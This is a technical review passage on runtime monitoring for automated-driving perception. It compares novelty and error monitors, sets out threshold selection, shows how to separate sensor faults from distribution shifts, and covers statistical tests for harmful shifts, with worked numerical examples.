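Approval rules increasingly require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has a separate part on assessing the credibility of virtual tools and documenting the assessment. An amendment extended the regulation's technical requirements for automated valet parking from 24 March 2026, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and allows virtual tests in validated environments, according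 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel UN technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world tests together, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing for vehicle rules more generally, participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports. Two international standards complement these rules. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations without any fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both require developers to justify their test methods, and a transfer study is one of the most direct ways to justify a synthetic test set.

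## What a runtime monitor should detect: unusual inputs or wrong outputs

Even a well-tested detector will sometimes miss a pedestrian, and on the road there are no labels to check its output against. A runtime monitor has to base its alarms on what is available at that moment, such as the image, the detector's internal features and its output. It can be a novelty monitor, which flags inputs that are unlike the training data, or an error monitor, which flags outputs that are likely to be wrong.

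Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a perfect error monitor and a perfect novelty monitor. For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the model's output and Ω(*x*) the right answer. The error monitor raises an alarm exactly when *f*(*x*) ≠ Ω(*x*). The novelty monitor raises one exactly when *x* does not come from the training distribution. If engineers improve the model without changing its training data, the error monitor raises fewer alarms, while the novelty monitor's alarms stay the same.

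The monitors disagree in the two mixed cases of the grid of usual and unusual inputs:

| Input and output | Perfect novelty monitor | Perfect error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input, right output | No alarm | No alarm |
| Usual input, wrong output | No alarm, so the error goes unnoticed | Alarm |
| Unusual input, right output | False alarm | No alarm |
| Unusual input, wrong output | Alarm | Alarm |

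The novelty monitor's alarm in the third row is a false alarm only if the monitor is meant to catch the detector's errors. If the vehicle isn't allowed to drive in snow, an alarm on a snowy street is justified even when the detector has found every person in the image.

### How monitors compute their scores

Monitors usually calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

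Many novelty scores measure how rare the model's internal features are. Engineers run the training images through the network and save the list of numbers *z* that a chosen layer produces for each. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes these lists as *K* overlapping clusters:

p(*z*) = Σ πₖ × N(*z*; μₖ, Σₖ)

The sum runs over the clusters, where πₖ is cluster *k*'s share of the data, μₖ is its centre, Σₖ is its spread, and N is the normal distribution. The novelty score is −log p(*z*), which rises as *z* moves away from the clusters. For example, if *z* is a single number and the only cluster has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score is 0.9 at *z* = 0 and 5.4 at *z* = 3. A simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far *z* is from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the data.

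Such scores work only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new input from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

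Another novelty score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, which the automatic validators studied by Riccio and Tonella also use. The score is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the image and its rebuilt version. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, uses this score with a threshold of 0.004. Once the monitor rejects an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly in later frames. This rule relies on each scenario having only one object.

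An error monitor can use the model's own confidence. A classifier's output is suspect when its highest class probability is low. Other monitors measure uncertainty, for example by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs vary. A detector's confidence scores can't reveal a pedestrian it missed completely, because there is no box to score.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a LiDAR detector on nuScenes and counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle. A monitor that treated a low maximum confidence score as a warning had an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. The researchers suggest this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the maximum score.

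The remaining approach is to train a classifier on the detector's past errors. This idea predates deep learning, according to *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021). Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a detector, froze it and ran it on labelled images not used in its training. They marked an image as an error if the detector missed any labelled object. They then trained a small network to predict this mark from features from four stages of the detector. For comparison, they trained another monitor on the detector's confidence scores alone.

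| Images and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, internal features |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 |

Internal features helped considerably on KITTI but hardly at all on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting. Some of the apparent false alarms on KITTI came from missing labels. In one image, the detector had correctly found distant vehicles that nobody had labeled.

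Yatbaz and colleagues also compared a novelty score with a network trained on past misses. The novelty score, based on the distance to the 50 most similar training frames without a miss, reached an AUROC of 0.617. The trained network reached 0.679 with the same features, and 0.704 with a better selection of features from four successive frames. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the 0.704 version would also raise an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without a miss. The test set has 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, so this monitor would give about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct, slightly more than the 15% expected from random alarms.

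### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Researchers have often tested monitors on how well they recognise unfamiliar images, even when the monitors' stated purpose was to prevent errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that novelty is only a poorly defined proxy for error. They brightened test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the images become "unusual", but it is usually clear whether each answer is right.

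The test of the stand-in used three collections of small images: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show everyday objects, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. Each was paired with nine other sets. Three contained new classes, three contained images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier. Running every pairing on two networks gave 54 test cases.

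The researchers first simulated a perfect novelty monitor, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. Even on images from new classes, its median recall for errors was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These recall figures depend heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 800 of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images from new classes. A perfect novelty monitor catches 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or 93%. With only 100 images from new classes, it catches 100 of 900 errors, or 11%. In ordinary traffic, where new objects are rare, a novelty monitor could miss a much larger share of errors than it did in this experiment.

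Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. One used the Mahalanobis distance. Another, Outside-the-Box, flags any input whose feature values fall outside boxes drawn around those of the training images. The other four used either the classifier's highest probability or an "energy" score computed from its raw outputs, each with and without ReAct, a step that clips extreme internal values.

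The monitors ranked differently depending on whether the researchers counted errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall only for errors, and the benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see when they counted errors. A team that chose its monitor by how well it detected unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for detecting errors. The comparison used significance tests across the 54 cases, so it doesn't show how many more errors the wrong monitor would miss.

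What a monitor is meant to detect also affects how engineers should fit it. If the goal is to catch errors, training images that the model gets wrong shouldn't count as examples of safe inputs. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached the same conclusion independently. Across a wider range of shifts, the classifier's highest probability was the best score overall, ahead of several more elaborate methods. They also point out that a monitor that changes the classifier can improve its AUROC by causing additional errors that are easy to spot. They recommend measuring the error rate among the outputs the monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so that additional errors count against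 the monitor. These experiments all used image classifiers, so they don't cover objects that a detector misses completely.

### The case for novelty detection

The best argument for novelty monitors is that nobody can collect examples of errors on unforeseen inputs. A classifier trained on past errors may miss a new kind of failure that looks different. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog that crosses the road in front of a system trained on a dataset with no class for dogs. The model can't return the right answer, so recognising the dog as new is enough to know that the output is wrong. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), classifiers trained on specific failure data generalised less well to crash videos from another dataset than a monitor that reasoned from a list of known failure modes. That monitor isn't a novelty monitor, so the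 result supports only the concern about trained classifiers.

Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their novelty monitor measured only four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It raised an alarm if any of these was in the extreme range of the training data. Their error monitor compared the detector's internal features with those from correct detections in training. The table gives percentages of all images in each test.

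| Test images | Detector wrong | Novelty monitor: errors caught | Novelty monitor: right outputs rejected | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

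On ordinary images, the monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the novelty monitor rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. With noise or fog, the novelty monitor caught nearly every error, while the error monitor missed most of them. But the novelty monitor rejected all the noisy images and 95% of the foggy ones, so it was detecting the condition rather than individual errors. Rejecting nearly every image is sensible when a camera is broken, but in fog it would leave a vehicle unable to drive for hours. Frosted blur affected the four properties less, and the novelty monitor missed most of the errors on those images too.

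This error monitor was not trained on examples of errors, so one that was might do better. Still, the results are a good reason to use both kinds of monitor. When Dario and colleagues combined these two monitors with a check of the aircraft's position and orientation, they caught nearly half of the errors on ordinary images, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images.

A vehicle may also have to stay within its operational design domain whether or not its perception is working. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft United Nations regulation that would require manufacturers to define this domain, including weather and lighting. If a car is approved only for dry roads, its manufacturer has no evidence that its detector will find pedestrians in snow.

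But novelty scores are a crude way to enforce such limits, because the training data and the permitted conditions often don't match. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of their training images met their specified landing conditions, and they removed the rest. A novelty monitor fitted to the full set would have treated some forbidden conditions as normal. Where a vehicle can check a limit directly, for example with a rain sensor or a map, a simple rule is more reliable. Novelty monitors are most useful for conditions that no other sensor measures, such as noise in the camera image.

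### An audit of monitors for lane maps and planned paths

Some monitors use a model's internal features, which show more of its processing than the final output does. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests whether these features help predict errors in LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, which plans the vehicle's path.

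LaneSegNet's error was the average distance between the predicted lanes and the true lanes matched to them. A frame counted as a failure if this exceeded half a metre. The novelty monitors used Gaussian mixture models with 32 or 64 clusters on features reduced to 128 numbers. The trained monitors were small neural networks that learned from past failures. One used only the predicted lanes, described by 167 numbers such as their length, curvature, width and confidence.

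| What the monitor used | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features from all the cameras | Novelty | 0.636 |
| Features of the bird's-eye view | Novelty | 0.729 |
| Features of the cameras and bird's-eye view | Trained | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Trained | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and internal features | Trained | 0.811 |

Novelty was a useful signal, but the trained monitors did better, and the best one needed no access to the model's internals. Adding internal features to the predicted lanes changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% range of −0.035 to 0.008. Combining the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs improved the AUROC by 0.007, which could be due to chance.

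The distance covers only matched lanes, so lanes that LaneSegNet missed or falsely detected did not affect the result. Such errors may be harder to detect with an output-based monitor, because a missing lane leaves nothing to measure. The result therefore doesn't show that a monitor can recognise missed pedestrians from output alone.

For VAD, Advani and colleagues compared the planned path with the human driver's over three seconds. Under one definition, a plan failed if the average distance between the two paths was more than 2 metres. Another definition also included plans that hit a road user the human driver avoided. The output-based monitor used the planned path, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the ego state (the vehicle's own motion).

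| Definition of failure | Trained on internal features | Trained on path, command and ego state | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| More than 2 m away, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Comes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | |

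Image novelty had an AUROC of 0.500 for the definition that includes collisions, which is no better than guessing. These frames came from the standard validation set of nuScenes, the dataset VAD was trained on, with no added fog, noise or other shift. The result shows that novelty doesn't identify the difficult frames in ordinary driving, but it is weak evidence of how useful novelty would be after a camera fault.

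The comparison also depended on choosing a strong alternative to internal features. For the definition that includes collisions, internal features reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for ego state and command alone and 0.815 for the path and command alone. Anyone who tested only one of these two alternatives would have concluded that internal access helps.

The output-based monitor has an advantage when the planned path is part of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore included failures such as contact with the road boundary and closeness to other road users, which depend on surroundings that are not in this monitor's input. Internal features still gave no clear benefit. The monitors were small, and a more powerful one might extract more from the same features. But anyone who proposes a monitor based on internal features should show that it beats one based on the outputs.

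### Why turning inflated the scores

Some of the planner results look better than they are because the monitors could recognise turns. VAD's final direction was often off by more than 10 degrees in turns, but rarely when the vehicle was driving straight. The driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795, although it contains nothing about the quality of the plan.

In an invented example, VAD fails on 18 of 900 frames from straight stretches and 40 of 100 frames from turns. A monitor gives every turn frame the same high score and every straight frame the same low one. It can't separate failures from successes within either group, so its AUROC in each is 0.5. But its AUROC over all 1,000 frames is 0.81, because most failures occur on turns and most successes on straight stretches.

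Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. On strongly curved paths, all monitors performed close to chance at predicting whether the final direction would be wrong. Detection of sideways errors of more than 1 metre suffered less, but the best AUROC still fell from 0.909 overall to about 0.70 on these paths. A monitor that slows the vehicle in every turn may still be useful, but a rule based on the steering angle could do the same. Engineers should report AUROC separately for turns and straight driving, and probably also for day and night or for empty and crowded streets.

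### Setting the threshold

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor works well at the threshold the vehicle uses. On KITTI with the DETR detector, Keser and Knoll's monitor had a higher AUROC than one that used only the detector's last stage (0.912 vs. 0.891). But at the chosen thresholds, Keser and Knoll's monitor missed 21% of the error frames, while the last-stage monitor missed 6%.

To set a threshold, engineers calculate the scores on labelled images, try every possible cut-off and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure. Two common measures are

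Youden's J = recall − false-alarm rate

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger one. A threshold with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 has a J of 0.50 and a g-mean of 0.75. Advani and colleagues chose their threshold using Youden's J, without using the final test data. Neither J nor the g-mean accounts for missing a pedestrian being worse than braking unnecessarily, so a vehicle maker may prefer a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

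Choosing a threshold is harder when nobody has seen the shift yet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared four sets of images for tuning the threshold: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images plus examples of the coming shift, of other shifts, or of both. It used four monitors and the same kinds of classifiers and shifts as Guérin and colleagues, which gave 216 cases for each tuning set.

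Thresholds worked best when they were tuned with examples of the shift the monitor would later face. Many published results are therefore probably too optimistic, because researchers often tune and test a monitor on the same kind of shift. When the shift was unknown, the best choice was to tune the threshold on ordinary images alone, maximising the g-mean. Adding examples of other shifts didn't help, because they were so varied that they spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, which made a good threshold harder to find.

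The measure used to tune the threshold also mattered. In early trials, tuning for F1 produced thresholds so low that the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. A common rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. This rule gave fewer false alarms than tuning for g-mean, but it caught fewer errors and balanced the two worse overall. The study compares ranks and doesn't test object detectors, so it is better evidence for how to choose a threshold than for how many errors a vehicle's monitor would miss.

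Later work has looked for thresholds with guarantees. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses scores from earlier successful runs to set a separate threshold for each moment of a robot's task. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm to a chosen level, but like Hoxha and colleagues' 90% guarantee, the limit can fail under distribution shift. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs weaker assumptions. The test accumulates evidence over time that a system's error rate has become too high, while controlling the rate of false alarms. It can show that a detector has become unreliable, but not whether to trust a single frame.

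A monitor can also keep adjusting its threshold after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) did this for robots in simulation, with a target of false alarms on 10% of successful runs. The actual rate was 8% to 9% in most tests, compared with 8% to 23% for a fixed method. When several changes occurred together and failures became frequent, the adjusting method's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

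The method updated its threshold only after successful runs. When the researchers updated it after every run, the monitor began to classify failures as normal, and the share of failures it caught fell from 94% to 29%. A robot can often check whether it has completed its task, but a vehicle usually gets no signal that its detector missed a pedestrian. Unless people label some of the recordings, a vehicle that adjusts its own threshold could stop flagging the errors it is supposed to catch.

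## Telling a perception fault from a distribution shift in operation

A smear of dirt on a camera lens and a patch of fog can produce the same pixels. Any score calculated from that one image, whether it measures novelty or likely error, is then the same in both cases. Bayes' rule shows why the image can't settle the question:

odds of fault to shift after seeing the image = odds before × p(image | fault) ÷ p(image | shift)

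If both causes make the image equally likely, seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. Fog may still be the better guess on a November morning, but only because the date makes fog more likely.

Hodge and colleagues count both as causes of covariate shift. *From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in small devices that run AI locally, where a drop in confidence can come from a noisy sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted hardware or overheating.

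### Evidence beyond a single image

To separate the causes, a monitor needs signals that they affect differently. The table shows what an engineer would typically expect.

| Cause | Sensor self-test | Other sensors | Checks on the output | Novelty score | Persistence | Replay of stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty or damaged lens | Often fails | Disagree with this camera | Often fail | High | Follows the vehicle until someone cleans or repairs the lens | Normal |
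| Frozen camera image | Fails if it tests for change | Disagree once the scene moves | May pass, because nothing flickers | Normal | Follows the vehicle | Normal |
| Software fault that appeared after release | Passes | Often disagree | Often fail | Normal or high | Follows the vehicle | Output has changed |
| Weakness the model has always had | Passes | Sometimes disagree | Sometimes fail | Often normal | Returns in similar scenes | Normal |
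| Unfamiliar fog | Passes | Other cameras have the same problem | Sometimes fail | High | Ends with the fog | Normal |
| New kind of object | Passes | May disagree | Sometimes fail | Sometimes high | Ends when the object is gone | Normal |

None of these signals is conclusive. Fog can wet a lens, and it also weakens LiDAR returns, so two sensors may agree because both have missed the same pedestrian. Combining signals is more informative. For example, dirt usually affects one camera and stays at the same pixels while the scene moves past, whereas fog affects all the cameras and hides distant objects more than near ones.

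Replaying stored images tests the software separately from the camera and the surroundings. The vehicle feeds a reference image into the software at the point where camera images normally enter, then compares the result with the one engineers saved at release. Suppose the detector gave a cyclist in the stored image a score of 0.82 at release and now gives 0.61. The lens and the weather can't affect a stored image, so something in the software or the computer must have changed. If the score is still 0.82, the software and computer are probably working as they did at release, and the cause of any problem on the road is more likely to be the camera or the surroundings.

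Replaying reference images can produce the same output as the saved run even when perception is faulty. A model that has always missed pedestrians in dark coats will miss them in the replay too. A fault in the image decoder also goes undetected if the reference images enter the software after decoding. Some faults appear only when the computer is hot or busy, so the vehicle should replay images during a drive as well as at start-up, without interrupting live perception.

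At General Motors, Hu (2020), in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, used simple measurements to separate several faults in a detector. The software checks them in this order:

1. If a frame takes much longer than usual to process, there is a timing fault.
2. If the values in an image or network layer barely vary from place to place, data is missing.
3. If the data is identical to that of the previous frame, it has frozen.
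4. If the detector's boxes differ too much from reference boxes, the detector is giving wrong results.

The software skips the later checks when data is missing or frozen, because a blank image can't be used to assess the detector. In the tests, a normal frame took about 0.49 seconds and a deliberately delayed one took 1.38 seconds. The method identified all the faults that Hu introduced, but the test used only 50 frames. The reference boxes came from hand-labelled positions, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. Hu mentions predetermined images as a possible reference for future work.

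The fourth check can't separate a fault from a shift. Hu produced wrong results by taking a detector trained on everyday photographs and running it on footage from a test vehicle without adapting it, so the "fault" was largely a reaction to a distribution shift. The method can tell a broken data path from wrong detections, but it doesn't identify what caused the wrong detections.

### When two faults look the same

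Engineers distinguish detecting a fault (noticing that something is wrong) from isolating it (finding out what is wrong). Both start from residuals, the differences between what the system measures and what it should measure. A residual above a threshold counts as a failed test, and the pattern of failed tests that a fault produces is called its signature.

Suppose a vehicle has separate camera, LiDAR and radar detectors, and software compares their lists of objects in pairs:

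| What went wrong | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a pedestrian | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| LiDAR misses a pedestrian | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar reports something that isn't there | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and LiDAR both miss a pedestrian | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The last two rows are identical, so these comparisons can't distinguish a false radar detection from a real pedestrian that the other two sensors missed. A rule that selects the explanation with the fewest faults would treat the radar as faulty, which could be fatal if the pedestrian is real.

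*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a general condition for when faults can be isolated. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault correctly when at most κ are present. This holds exactly when no two sets of up to κ faults can produce the same results. With reliable comparisons, the three detectors above are 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), adapted the idea from research on multiprocessor computers that began in the late 1960s.

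Diagnosability also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues used 18 tests to analyse obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The tests compare results from the camera, LiDAR and radar, as well as the combined results.

| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything it covers is faulty | Up to 5 |
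| It may pass if everything it covers is faulty | Up to 3 |
| It may pass whenever something it covers is faulty | 0 |

The second assumption allows two detectors to make the same mistake. The third is the easiest to satisfy in practice, but it does not guarantee identification, although identification may still succeed in many cases.

The researchers therefore also used a probabilistic method, which learns from examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then searches for the most likely set of faults. In a driving simulator, it correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, only slightly more than the 92.4% for a simple rule that always labels the less reliable of two disagreeing parts as faulty. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most possible failures are absent at any moment. The probabilistic method found 67% of the failures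 that occurred, and 85% of the failures it reported were real.

The simple rule was better at detecting whether anything was wrong, with an accuracy of 89% compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could reasonably use the simple rule to trigger caution and the probabilistic method to find the source of the problem.

In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it, but the camera and LiDAR detectors did not. The monitor identified the camera's miss 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view. The camera and LiDAR detectors still missed it, so the detectors' outputs no longer conflicted and the alarm stopped.

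The monitor correctly identified that the camera detector had failed, but it did not identify the cause. Antonante and colleagues treat an unfamiliar input as one of the ways a detector can fail, so a damaged model and a new kind of animal could lead to the same diagnosis. To tell them apart, an engineer would have to add tests whose results differ between the two causes, such as replaying stored images.

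### Choosing an action that separates the causes

If the available signals fit two causes equally well, the vehicle can take an action that changes what it observes. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing that action. The method is counterfactual because the software calculates what its tests would show if each possible fault were present.

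The software first measures properties of the camera data, such as the number of recognisable points, the number of pixels that don't move, and sharpness. For each possible fault *j* and action *u*, it then predicts the distribution of these results *r*:

p(*r* | *u*, *j*) = ∫ p(*r* | *x*, *j*) × p(*x* | *u*) d*x*

Here *x* is the robot's position and motion. The first factor comes from experiments where engineers cause the fault on purpose, and the second from the robot's estimate of where the action will take it. The same fault looks different from different viewpoints, so the prediction has to include motion, and one fixed threshold can cause false alarms.

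After each action, the software updates the probability *w* of each fault:

new *w*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ × p(*r* | *u*, *j*) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ × p(*r* | *u*, *i*)

To choose the next action, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For each fault, the software adds two quantities:

detectability = *D*(results with this fault ‖ results without a fault)

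isolation = Σ *D*(results with this fault ‖ results with another fault)

It weights each fault's total by that fault's current probability and subtracts a penalty if the action takes the robot too far from its planned path. A search program tries sequences of actions in simulation and picks the best.

The same reasoning applies to the dirty lens. Suppose dirt and fog are equally likely, and each has an 80% chance of blurring an image. Another blurred image leaves the odds at 50:50, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0. The vehicle then washes the lens. The image then has a 70% chance of clearing if the cause is dirt and a 2% chance if it is fog. For the image after washing, the divergence of the dirt prediction from the fog prediction is about 2.1. If the image clears, the probability of dirt rises to 0.35 ÷ 0.36, or 97%. If it stays blurred, the probability falls to 0.15 ÷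 0.64, or 23%, because washing doesn't always remove dirt.

Han and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a spacecraft that observes an asteroid and can turn its camera. The three problems were unwanted rotation, a broken lens, and a view with too little visible detail, so they included both hardware damage and difficult surroundings. When the problems were severe, every method, including fixed thresholds, identified the right one within 0.4 seconds. When they were mild, only the method that chose its actions succeeded.

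This is a small test, and the method assumes only one fault is present at a time, but a car in fog can also have a dirty lens. If the true cause is not on the list, the software will assign its probability to the wrong causes. A car also has fewer safe actions than a spacecraft, though it can wash a lens, change the exposure, compare overlapping cameras or slow down.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

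A single frame gives little evidence of a gradual change, so some monitors accumulate evidence over many frames. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether the error rate has risen, since many shifts are harmless.

Their test uses two bounds. *U* is an upper bound on the error rate before release, and *L*ₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate in operation after *t* labelled examples. The engineer also chooses a tolerance ε. The test raises an alarm when

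*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

Suppose a detector missed 8% of the pedestrians in its release test, with an upper bound of 10.5% on its miss rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm threshold is 15.5%. In operation, the detector misses 20% of the pedestrians labelled so far. If there are few labels, the lower bound on this miss rate might be 12%, and the test raises no alarm. If the miss rate stays at 20% as labels accumulate, the lower bound rises past 15.5% and triggers the alarm.

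The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, because the engineer checks it repeatedly. Recalculating an ordinary statistical bound with a 10% error probability adds another chance of a false alarm each time. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the false-alarm rate of such a bound soon exceeded 10%. Their test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long it runs.

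Their experiments show that the amount of visible change in an image is a poor predictor of harm. For a network that reads handwritten digits, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least disturbing of the changes. In a test with photographs of everyday objects, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful, but a novelty monitor might have raised an alarm for all three.

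The guarantee requires independent examples, so an engineer could treat each drive, rather than each frame, as one example and use its average error rate. The test can also be slow to detect a late change, because *L*ₜ concerns the average since monitoring began. If a detector misses 8% of 9,000 pedestrians and then 30% of the next 1,000, the overall miss rate is only 10.2%. To reduce this delay, the engineer can start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm, but still limits how often false alarms occur on average. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is shorter for more harmful shifts.

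The larger obstacle is that the test needs true labels for a random sample of the recordings. The labels can arrive late, but someone has to produce them. The method is therefore better suited to a manufacturer monitoring a fleet over days or weeks than to braking decisions in a car.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. They let a second model label many images automatically and use a few human labels to correct the result. In its simplest form, the estimate is

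error rate = automatic estimate on many images + (true rate − automatic estimate) on the hand-labelled images

Suppose the automatic labels give a miss rate of 12% on a large set of images. On a small hand-labelled sample, they give 11%, but the true rate for that sample is 15%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model saves little hand labelling. Methods without human labels need assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which Zhang and colleagues point out are hard to verify. They tested their method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its benefit for driving detectors is unknown.

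An alarm from either test shows that errors have increased. A software fault can trigger it just as well as snow can.

### Splitting a rise in the error rate

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and right answers. Let *P* be the data from before release and *Q* the data from operation. *R*(P) and *R*(Q) are the error rates for a given kind of input in each. They can only be compared on inputs that occur in both, so the method creates a shared mix *S*, which gives each input a weight proportional to

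p(*x*) × q(*x*) ÷ (p(*x*) + q(*x*))

The change in the average error rate is then the sum of three parts:

- familiar inputs that are harder: average of *R*(P) over *S* − average of *R*(P) over *P*
- a changed relation: average of *R*(Q) − *R*(P) over *S*
- new or rare inputs: average of *R*(Q) over *Q* − average of *R*(Q) over *S*

In an invented example, a detector's miss rate rises from 7% to 17.3%:

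| | Clear | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before release | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Share in operation | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share in the shared mix | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Miss rate before release | 5% | 10% | Unknown |
| Miss rate in operation | 9% | 14% | 30% |

In the shared mix, the old miss rates average 7.5% and the new ones 11.5%, so the changed relation between inputs and misses accounts for 4 points of the increase. Harder familiar inputs account for 0.5 points and the new inputs, snow, for 5.8 points. Snow therefore accounts for more than half of the increase, but the detector has also become worse in clear weather and rain.

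Real images don't fall cleanly into three categories, so the method trains a classifier to predict whether an input comes from before release or from operation. Inputs the classifier can't place confidently are common to both, and the method gives them the most weight. The engineer needs true labels for inputs from both periods, but fewer from operation than training a new model would require.

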